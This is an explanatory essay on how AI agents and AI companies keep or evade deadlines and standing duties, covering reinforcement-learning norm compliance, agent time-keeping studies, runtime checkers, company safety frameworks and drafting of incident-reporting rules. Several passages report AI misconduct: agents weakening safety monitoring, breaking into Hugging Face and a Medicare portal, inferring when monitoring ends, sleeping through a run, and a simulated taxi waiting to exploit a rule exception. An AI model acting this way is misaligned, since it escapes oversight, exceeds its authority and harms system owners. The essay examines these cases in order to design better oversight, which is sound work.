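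The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but an agent may still learn such a rule in practice. When the researchers ran existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem, the algorithms learned to choose correctly but needed far more practice as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A designer who knows the smallest probability in the environment can restore the guarantee. A designer can also replace "eventually" with a softer version, such as a discounted one. Yang and colleagues conjecture that agents can learn some of these softer rules with the guarantee, but the agent then learns the softer rule instead of the original.

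### Penalising breaches

An ordinary reward depends only on the agent's current situation, which may not show whether the agent filed a report an hour ago. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) cites proofs that rewards of this kind can't capture every requirement written in linear temporal logic. Designers therefore give the agent a small memory that records which duties are in force.

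Designers must decide whether to reward compliance or penalise breaches. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) chose penalties in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. An agent that has no duty at the moment is technically complying, so rewarding compliance can lead it to prolong its run to collect more reward. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) call this "procrastination" in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*.

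Their method describes each duty by the events that break it. In the notation used earlier, the reporting and security duties become:

- **Deadline duty:** F (*discovered* and (not-*reported* until *deadline*))
- **Standing duty:** F (*deployed* and (not-*decommissioned* until not-*secure*))

The first formula uses the strong "until", so it can become true only if the deadline arrives. An open-ended duty therefore never produces a penalty.

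How the memory resets after a breach depends on the duty. If the agent misses a deadline, it receives one penalty and the memory returns to its starting point until the next incident. If it lets security lapse, the duty stays in force and the agent receives another penalty at every step until it ends the lapse. Justice Dixon made the same distinction between failing to build a fence and failing to keep a building in repair. Because the memory resets after a missed deadline, the agent gains nothing by filing late unless the designer adds a second duty with its own deadline, as in Broersen's nested formula.

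The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always has some action that is best for every rule at once. Neufeld and colleagues ranked conflicting rules strictly by importance. The 2026 paper found a drawback with this. If there is always some risk of breaking the top rule, an agent may give up its task and ignore every other rule to reduce that risk slightly. This could easily happen with a broad standing duty such as "never let anyone be harmed". The new version lets a large improvement on a lower rule outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one. The researchers tested it in the video game Pac-Man.

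### The taxi that waited until evening

Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi to collect a passenger and drive to a building. For each action, the taxi learned to estimate the expected reward and number of rule violations. It chose the action with the fewest expected violations and used the expected reward only to break ties. Its three rules were all prohibitions, and therefore standing duties: no driving on the pavement, no speeding, and no stopping on the road. Some had exceptions. For example, the taxi could speed if it was evening and the passenger was running late.

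In the first version, the taxi lost up to 1 point at every step. It learned to avoid violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79. It missed the other two points because it tracked time only in blocks of five steps. It couldn't detect when morning was about to become day, so it stepped back instead of picking up its passenger.

In another version, Alcaraz removed the penalty for time the taxi spent empty. The taxi then earned the maximum score of 140.5 without breaking a rule, by waiting to collect its passenger until evening, when the speeding ban no longer applied. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". He also describes a tram that waits at a stop until it is behind schedule, because late trams may exceed the speed limit.

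He tested three remedies on six small problems, in which an agent could sometimes get around a rule by causing an exception to it.

| What the agent aims for | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1 of 6 |
| Also avoids using exceptions that it caused | 4 of 6 |
| Also prefers any route that needs no exception | 5 of 6 |
| Also accepts an exception that arose while it pursued another legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

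The last remedy allows for an agent that shares energy with its neighbours and so gains the right to buy more. Alcaraz designed the problems and the remedies, and each problem has only a handful of predictable outcomes. The perfect score shows that his definitions work as he intended, but it is weak evidence about agents in more complicated settings.

### How well language models keep time

A language model can read a rule in ordinary words, so it doesn't have to learn every rule by trial and error. But *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model observes tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, and has no direct sense of how long they take. An agent must therefore check a clock or work out the time from other clues.

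Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three agents on 222 tasks, including science questions, programming and research. The agents were Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex. They asked each agent to work on a task "for a full" period, using three different periods for each task, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The periods ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

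| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Finished too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Finished too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error | 2.9 times too long or short | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Extra running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The request contains a standing duty to keep working until the time is up. Astra almost always worked long enough, but Fable did so in fewer than half of its runs. The two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, had more trouble stopping. Sol overran in nearly half of its runs and Astra in a third, though Astra's overruns were usually short. The instruction didn't forbid overruns, so these figures measure how well the agents controlled their working time and don't show that they would ignore a firm order to stop.

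Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long the researchers had asked it to take. The request had more effect on open-ended work, such as improving a program. On two of the questions, Fable also started timing itself late. When asked to take 75 seconds on one of them, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. It had counted from its first look at the clock, much as a company might count its 15 days from when its lawyers classify an incident.

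The difference comes mainly from the models. When the researchers swapped the software on a smaller set of tasks, Fable did no better in Codex. But Astra's share of on-time runs fell from 61% to 27% in Claude Code, so the software matters too.

An agent can also fill the time without doing anything useful. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 on-time runs of Astra working on longer tasks with tools. In 11 it was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and put itself to sleep until the time was up. A user who checked only the finishing time could not tell these runs apart. Sleeping may be harmless if the task is done, and for nearly two thirds of the tasks the longest run scored the same as the shortest. But an agent told to watch something for an hour would breach its duty if it slept.

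To meet a deadline, an agent must also know how long its work will take. All three models usually overestimated this, with typical errors of a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Overestimating is the safer mistake because it leads the agent to start early. But more than a third of the forecasts from Fable and Astra were not too high.

The models were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, as long as they could see timestamps and similar clues. Without those clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. *ChronoState* (2026) feeds the elapsed time to a model through a channel separate from the text it reads, but tests this in a controlled setting rather than with full agents.

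An agent with access to the time may not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether agents notice that information has gone out of date between messages. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the agents kept failing even when they had timestamps. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test. The *AgentTime* experiments covered three agents and one wording of the request, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 since then.

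### Instructions whose moment comes later

Some instructions require an agent to act later, or to undo an action if circumstances change. *Words to World* (2026) tested whether agents could follow such instructions in a simulated home. Agents had to run a device for a set time, check whether it had worked, or cancel a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of the 15 tasks that had them, and the OpenAI models Astra and Sol each did so in 8. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, but all three agents failed at least a third of the tasks. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

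Agents sometimes scheduled an action but didn't get the result in time. A scheduled command does nothing if the device can't carry it out, and an agent that never checks won't find out. An instruction to "warm the room by 6 p.m." means the room should be warm by then, so the agent has to start early enough, measure the temperature, and leave time to try something else if the first attempt fails.

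A standing instruction can also fail if the agent misjudges what a later instruction allows. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. They lapsed in a standing duty because they treated an ordinary request as a release condition, not because they lost track of time.

### Checking an agent while it runs

Software outside an agent can keep track of the agent's duties. For example, an agent might have the rule "report every anomaly within 10 minutes" and need 3 minutes to send a report. It finds one anomaly at 12:00 and another at 12:04. A program that checks every action could work as follows.

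| Time | What happens | Duties on the checker's list | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent finds anomaly A | A due by 12:10 | Allows any action |
| 12:04 | The agent finds anomaly B | A due by 12:10, B due by 12:14 | Allows any action |
| 12:07 | The agent hasn't started on A | The same | Blocks everything except reporting A |
| 12:10 | The report on A arrives | B due by 12:14 | Allows any action |
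| 12:11 | The agent hasn't started on B | B due by 12:14 | Blocks everything except reporting B |
| 12:14 | No report on B has arrived | B breached | Records the breach and alerts a person |

Each anomaly has its own deadline, so a second anomaly doesn't postpone the first deadline. The checker steps in 3 minutes before each deadline, because after that the agent can't finish in time. But the checker can't force the agent to report. The agent could still sleep from 12:11 to 12:14, as Astra sometimes did.

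*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes an earlier kind of checker, which uses automated logical reasoning to remove any action that would break a rule. This checker would have acted too late because, as Alcaraz objects, an action can be legal now and still make a later breach unavoidable. For instance, starting another job at 12:07 breaks no rule but makes the 12:10 deadline impossible to meet. To prevent this, the checker needs an estimate of how long a report takes. The estimate should come from measured times, because the agents' own forecasts are a poor guide.

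An agent can also miss a deadline by working through its duties in the wrong order. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) keep a queue and fulfil duties in the order they arose. Suppose at 12:01 an agent has two duties waiting. The older one takes 10 minutes and is due at 12:30, and the newer one takes 3 minutes and is due at 12:06. If the agent starts with the older duty, it misses the newer one's deadline, though it could have finished both on time by starting with the more urgent one.

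The checker also needs a rule for removing duties from its list. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), an action can create a duty that stays in force until something explicitly ends it. For example, an agent that unlocks a door must then get it locked again. The duty can't vanish from one moment to the next, as it could in the logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas studied. But the duty to lock the door has no deadline, so a checker would never have to intervene at any particular moment.

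The clock should be outside the agent's control. In the *AgentTime* experiments, agents could look up the time, but the official timer ran behind a barrier where they could neither see nor change it.

### When an agent's authority ends

An agent needs permission to spend money, change files or contact people, and that permission should end at some point. Under the September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, an agent and its user should agree on what the agent may do before it works independently. The agreement must include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless someone renews its authority.

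An agent's authority can end at a set time, such as 5 p.m., or on a condition, such as "when the task is complete". Anyone can check whether the time has passed, but the agent usually decides when the task is complete. An agent that always finds one more thing to check could keep its authority indefinitely, so a condition of this kind also needs a fixed date when the authority ends even if the task is unfinished.

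Software can directly enforce a prohibition, such as a rule against acting after 5 p.m. An operator can give the agent passwords or access keys that expire at 5 p.m., so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent knowing the time. A duty to hand over unfinished work by 5 p.m. is harder to enforce, because the agent has to act before its access expires. The operator could require the handover at 4:45 and keep the access open until 5.

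Some agents may already try to find out when their runs will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation in which agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, used a regular outside signal to work out when they would be stopped. An agent can use that knowledge to finish its work on time. But if it also knew when monitoring would end, it could wait until then to do something its operators had forbidden. The *AgentTime* experiments did not test whether agents do this, and the researchers caution that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is trying to evade a monitor.

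## When is a deadline the wrong tool?

A deadline is the wrong tool when a safeguard is useful only while it is in force, or when a rushed decision could do lasting harm. A company that must secure its model weights by 1 March could comply that day and relax its security the next. But standing duties have weaknesses too, since lapses can go unnoticed and AI companies have written into their safety frameworks release conditions that only they can judge. Where a safeguard must always hold, it is usually best to keep the standing duty and require regular, dated proof of compliance.

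### Safeguards that must always hold

A deadline suits a report, which is still useful if it arrives late, but a developer has to keep its model weights secure every day. If the weights are secure on 364 days of the year and a thief copies them on the other day, the thief can run the model for years, and restoring security doesn't recover the copy.

Monitoring has to be continuous for a similar reason. If a monitor is off 1% of the time, it misses about 1% of the misconduct that happens at random moments. But an agent that knows when the monitor is off could misbehave only then, and the monitor would miss all of it. If the duty to monitor ended on a published date, the agent would know when monitoring stopped.

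Nobody knows in advance when a system will have to be shut down, so shutdown must be possible at all times. In November 2026 OpenAI described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the notation used earlier, the duty is G (*ordered* → F≤35 *stopped*), with time in seconds. This duty contains a deadline, but the duty to be able to meet it never ends, and a successful drill doesn't show that the mechanism will still work months later.

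Standing duties are also expensive for as long as they last. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Because monitoring is a continuing expense, unlike the one-time cost of a report, a company always has a reason to cut back on it.

### How a standing duty fails quietly

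The same OpenAI statement describes a gap in monitoring that became public only after a serious incident. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since required monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI may not have broken any promise, because it had not publicly promised to monitor everything. People can spot a missed deadline by checking the date, but nothing similar alerts them to a part of the system that nobody is monitoring.

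Vague wording can make a breach hard to recognize, even for someone looking for it. If a company must take "appropriate measures" to protect its weights, an inspector who finds an unlocked server still has to argue about what was appropriate. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights covers less, but the inspector can check compliance against a log.

A duty can also allow a company to report a lapse instead of preventing it. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will either stick to the safeguards that a report describes or keep a record of any important changes and disclose them, generally in a later report. Anthropic could weaken a safeguard in February, disclose this in July, and still comply with that clause. The policy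 also says Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but an outsider can't easily test whether it has.

Companies can also narrow a duty shortly before it applies. In May 2025, Anthropic first put into effect its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Earlier that month, it had removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal it made little difference. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

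### When companies may relax their safeguards

The release condition determines how useful a standing duty is, and in company frameworks the company usually decides whether that condition has been met. The wording changed considerably in 2025 and 2026.

| Framework | Duty | What ends or loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pause training of models at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security | The security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient |
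| Anthropic, May 2025 | Keep the required safeguards | A rival reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay such a model if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic matches those rivals |
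| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep the required safeguards | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and three further conditions hold |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Follow the framework's protocols | Other developers don't adopt similar ones |

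Anthropic's framework changed the most. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from March 2025, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so doubt was enough to trigger the duty to have those safeguards.

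The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the duty to pause training "until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", but a footnote allowed an exception. If a rival went ahead without equivalent protections and endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

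Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its list of versions (Anthropic, 2026) shows the July version as still current on 2 December. The policy's duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay until it can make a strong safety case, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close rivals have strong safeguards, it must delay until it matches them. If even one close rival has weak safeguards, neither duty applies.

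That third situation may well be the most common. The two duties also require "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in. Uncertainty now tends to leave the company with no duty to delay, whereas a year earlier uncertainty created that duty.

Anthropic has serious arguments for the change. If a careful developer stops and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) adds that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. It also notes that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, consider security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company that cannot meet its own standard has to stop indefinitely, break its promise or weaken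 the standard. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Critics replied that the old policy was valuable because it was unconditional. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

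OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts more limits on its exception for competitors. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025), reporting criticism of the clause, quoted OpenAI's shorter public summary: "we may adjust our requirements". Google DeepMind's clause, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, is looser. The company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it didn't promise to stay more protective than they were.

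Clauses like these can let one careless developer loosen everyone's duties. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. Two developers are at 10, and a third releases a comparable model at 4. The first two are then each allowed to drop to 5, because they would still be more protective than the third. If the third drops to 2, they can drop to 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this down, but each company can reason that its own reduction adds little to a danger that already exists. That reasoning may be right, because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use another that is equally capable.

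OpenAI's duty to halt development has a different weakness. It applies "until we have specified safeguards" that would meet the Critical standard, so as worded it ends once the company has written them down. A separate clause partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

This clause became relevant in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused many workloads but continued some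 Astra training under its strictest security rules. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the duty to halt had already ended or had never begun.

An amendment is the easiest release condition to meet. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. For example, Anthropic had promised to define its tests for the fourth safety level by the time it developed models at the third. It dropped the promise in March 2025, two months before it released its first model with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, and that its version history did not explicitly highlight the change.

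California's SB 53 limits amendments by requiring a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. But this duty covers only the framework published under the law. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI (2026) announced its own in May. A company can therefore keep its most demanding promises in a voluntary document and change them without breaking the law.

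Companies can also pause for longer than their policies require. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic can therefore use the date to review its safeguards, which is better than a pause that ends automatically. OpenAI used both a fixed period and a condition that summer. For two weeks it stopped one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Neither company said what evidence would be enough.

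### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The best-known evidence that deadlines can harm safety comes from medicine. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications within a set time, originally twelve months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. The FDA later shortened the twelve-month target to ten.

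In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drug approvals had bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
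| Given the FDA's most serious warning | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs run into such trouble, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong, and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and said the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and three other researchers again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline.

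The deadline may not have caused all of this. Reviewers probably finish easy applications early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may be riskier to begin with. Reviewers also didn't have to approve a drug to meet the deadline, since they could refuse it or ask for more data. But a tired reviewer with a few days left may find it easier to approve a drug than to write a detailed refusal that the company will challenge.

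Even if the effect is real, the deadlines may have been worth having. In another 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. Their upper estimate of the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew was about 56,000 years.

The drug studies are most relevant to decisions about whether a model is safe to release. A wrong approval can do harm before anyone corrects it, so an examiner who runs out of time should be able to withhold approval without missing the deadline. An incident report carries less risk because its author can amend it.

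Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said that the extra days had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. This is one company's account of its own missed deadline, and the company also benefited from a longer interval. But like the drug studies, it suggests that a close deadline affects quality, even when people meet it or narrowly miss it.

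### Thin reports and finished projects

Short reporting deadlines can produce reports of little use. Since May 2018, European data protection law has required organisations to report serious data breaches within 72 hours. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the British regulator, said that his office was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches. In roughly a third of these calls, the organisation decided after talking to his staff that it didn't need to report anything. Other reports were incomplete, and he complained that some callers' lawyers had not authorised them to give any details. Confusion was likely in the first months of a new law, and an early call can still help a regulator, but officials have to spend time sorting serious cases from the rest.

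Work can also stop once a company has met a deadline. As an earlier section showed, the number of companies with safety frameworks stopped growing after the Paris summit. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date, and took the goal off its roadmap on 19 October.

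The date seems to have worked well, and finishing early is the opposite of the rush before drug deadlines. But the goal only required the company to meet a certain standard once. Attackers will find new methods, and a system that beat them in 2026 may not do so in 2027. To stay ahead of them, the company needs a standing duty or a new goal. In a similar case in April, after launching a set of long-term security projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with detailed goals for each project.

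### Proving a standing duty by a date

A standing duty is easier to enforce if the company must also prove at regular intervals that it is complying. The company then has a periodic duty, such as G (F≤90 *proof*), alongside the standing duty, G *secure*. An outsider may never see a lapse in security, but anyone who is owed the proof can see that it hasn't arrived.

| Proof | How often | Who receives it |
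|---|---|---|
| Review of the safety framework under SB 53 | At least once a year | The public, if the framework changes |
| Summary of assessments of risk from internal use under SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state of California |
| Updated model report under the EU code | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions | The EU's AI Office |
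| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | The public, with some parts removed |
| Outside review of Anthropic's compliance with its policy | About once a year | Whoever Anthropic chooses to show it to |

A company can meet all of these deadlines without having good security. It may send California a summary that leaves out important weaknesses. The yearly outside review of Anthropic covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers may confirm that the right people signed a report without checking whether it was correct. A proof is more useful if an independent tester checks the safeguard itself, for instance by trying to steal a harmless file stored the same way as the model weights.

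Proofs also go out of date. Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report describes the company on 1 January and appears on 31 January, and the next is due six months later. On 30 July, the public's latest full account of the safeguards is almost seven months old. Anthropic must report separately on some riskier new models in the meantime, but that requirement doesn't cover every weakened safeguard.

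An inspection that covers only current conditions misses most short lapses. If an inspector visits every 90 days and a lapse lasts a week, a visit has about an 8% chance of falling within that week. More frequent visits help, but even weekly ones would usually miss a lapse of one afternoon. An inspector with a complete and reliable log of the period has a much better chance of finding the lapse, but a thief may already have taken the weights by then.

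Companies can also prepare for a date they know in advance. In 2010 Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, described how the bank had used short-term deals to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, then took the assets back a few days later. Its quarterly accounts therefore showed less debt than it usually carried. An AI developer could similarly tighten access to its weights in the week of an audit. Unannounced inspections make this harder, even if they are no more frequent than scheduled ones.

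### Systems that stop without a signal

Engineers often deal with the gap between checks by making a machine stop unless it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. Many computers contain a watchdog timer, a countdown that a working program keeps resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer, without anyone having to notice the fault.

An AI developer could set up a model to run only with a digital key that expires after three minutes, and have the monitoring system renew the key every minute. If the monitoring fails, the model stops within three minutes, so the duty to monitor largely enforces itself. By contrast, the failure might not appear in a quarterly report for months.

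The waiting time has to allow for harmless faults. Suppose one signal is sent each minute and one in a thousand gets lost at random. A model that stops after a single loss will stop about 526 times a year, while one that stops only after three losses in a row should stop about once in 1,900 years. Real faults tend to cluster, for example when a network fails, so three losses in a row would happen more often than that. Too many false alarms would tempt the staff to turn the mechanism off.

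OpenAI's monitoring rules give the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Otherwise, the teams "are expected to pause the activity". Doubt leads to a pause, as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy. But the 30 minutes begin with an alert, and a broken monitor may not send one. A system that needs a regular signal to keep running would stop in that case too.

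The signal also has to show that its sender is still doing the job. Many trains have a pedal that the driver must hold down to keep the train moving. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of his legs held the pedal in position. The train sped up and left the rails on a curve, killing him and six passengers. The pedal detected only pressure, so it could not show whether the driver was awake. A monitoring program could likewise keep renewing a model's key after the program has stopped reading what the model does. The renewal should therefore depend on a small test, such as whether the program has caught a harmless violation planted within the last minute.

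A shutdown timer suits systems that are safer when off. A hospital or power grid that depends on a model may need a backup before the model can safely stop by itself. The timer also does not replace the duty to guard the weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines without the timer.

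## How should a reporting or safety duty be written so that it is not put off?

A duty is hard to put off if an outsider can tell when it began, when it is late and what follows if nobody acts. Many AI rules don't make all of this clear. The Future of Life Institute lists Chinese rules that require companies to report misused AI to the authorities "promptly" and a 2025 promise by Anthropic to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections. Neither sets a deadline, and Anthropic's promise doesn't specify which entity.

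Suppose a law says, "The developer shall report serious incidents once its investigation is complete." OpenAI followed much the same policy after its agent broke into the Australian Medicare statistics site. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had aimed to give agencies a detailed account when its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Redrafting the clause takes ten decisions, and the reasons for them apply to most other duties too.

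### What the duty requires and when it begins

**The form of a duty should depend on whether its aim is a single act or a continuing state.** An aim is a single act if doing it once would be enough. One good report on an incident is enough, so reporting needs a deadline. The developer also has to keep the agent's logs until the investigation ends, which calls for a standing duty alongside the deadline. Without the logs, the developer could meet the deadline with a report that nobody can check.

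**The trigger should be an event that an outsider can verify.** Whether an incident is "serious" is a matter of judgment, and only the developer knows whether its investigation is "complete". A better trigger is an agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission, because the owner's server may record the entry, not just the developer's logs. This trigger also covers trivial cases, which is tolerable if the first report is short.

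**The clock should start at the earliest sign that the developer knew.** A good model is the US health privacy rules, which treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day that anyone on its staff, other than the culprit, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The time an engineer's message takes to reach a lawyer therefore counts towards the deadline. A warning from outside should also start the clock. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users and victims as well as companies, and the developer can't choose the date of a victim's message. The clause should join these events with "whichever is earlier".

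**The time allowed should depend on what the recipient needs.** The owner of a website with a security flaw needs to know within days, but a regulator studying the cause can wait for weeks. If a single report serves both, the owner will wait as long as the regulator. The drafter should also give short periods in hours and name a time zone, because the same event can fall on different dates in different countries. The Medicare break-in, for example, happened on 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia.

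### Later reports and later dates

**The duty should require a partial first report, then updates.** The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a company becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. Under international aviation rules, the country investigating an accident sends a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish its final report within twelve months. If it can't, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

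The rule should list the questions a first report must answer, because otherwise a developer could meet the duty by filing one sentence. Developers should be allowed to answer "not yet known" but not to leave a question blank.

**A duty that waits for another event should also have a longstop date.** This is a final deadline that applies even if the event hasn't happened. NIS2 has none for an incident that is still going on after a month. The company sends a progress report, and its final report is due a month after it has dealt with the incident, however long that takes. A clause could instead require the final report 14 days after the investigation ends or 60 days after the clock starts, whichever comes first. If the investigation is still open on day 60, the developer would file what it has and list the open questions.

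**A duty should state whether repeated triggers move its deadline.** Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, who described the problem of deadline shifting, handle it with two relations between rules. If a rule *blocks* itself, a second trigger creates no new duty while the first duty is running. If it *cancels* itself, the second trigger replaces the first duty and its deadline. Cancelling is sometimes right, as when someone announces over a loudspeaker that everybody has ten minutes to leave and repeats the announcement two minutes later.

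An incident-reporting rule should set a new deadline for a break-in at another system, but not for more evidence of the same break-in. Only a written decision by the regulator should cancel a deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also forbid loops in which different rules cancel each other. A drafter could create such a loop by accident by letting a reporting duty override confidentiality in one chapter and a confidentiality duty override reporting in another.

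**The clause should state what the developer owes after a breach.** Otherwise, once the deadline passes, the duty to report may become open-ended or disappear. The drafter need only add that the developer still owes the report and that each further 24 hours without it is a separate breach. This also settles how many violations there are when a report is 25 days late.

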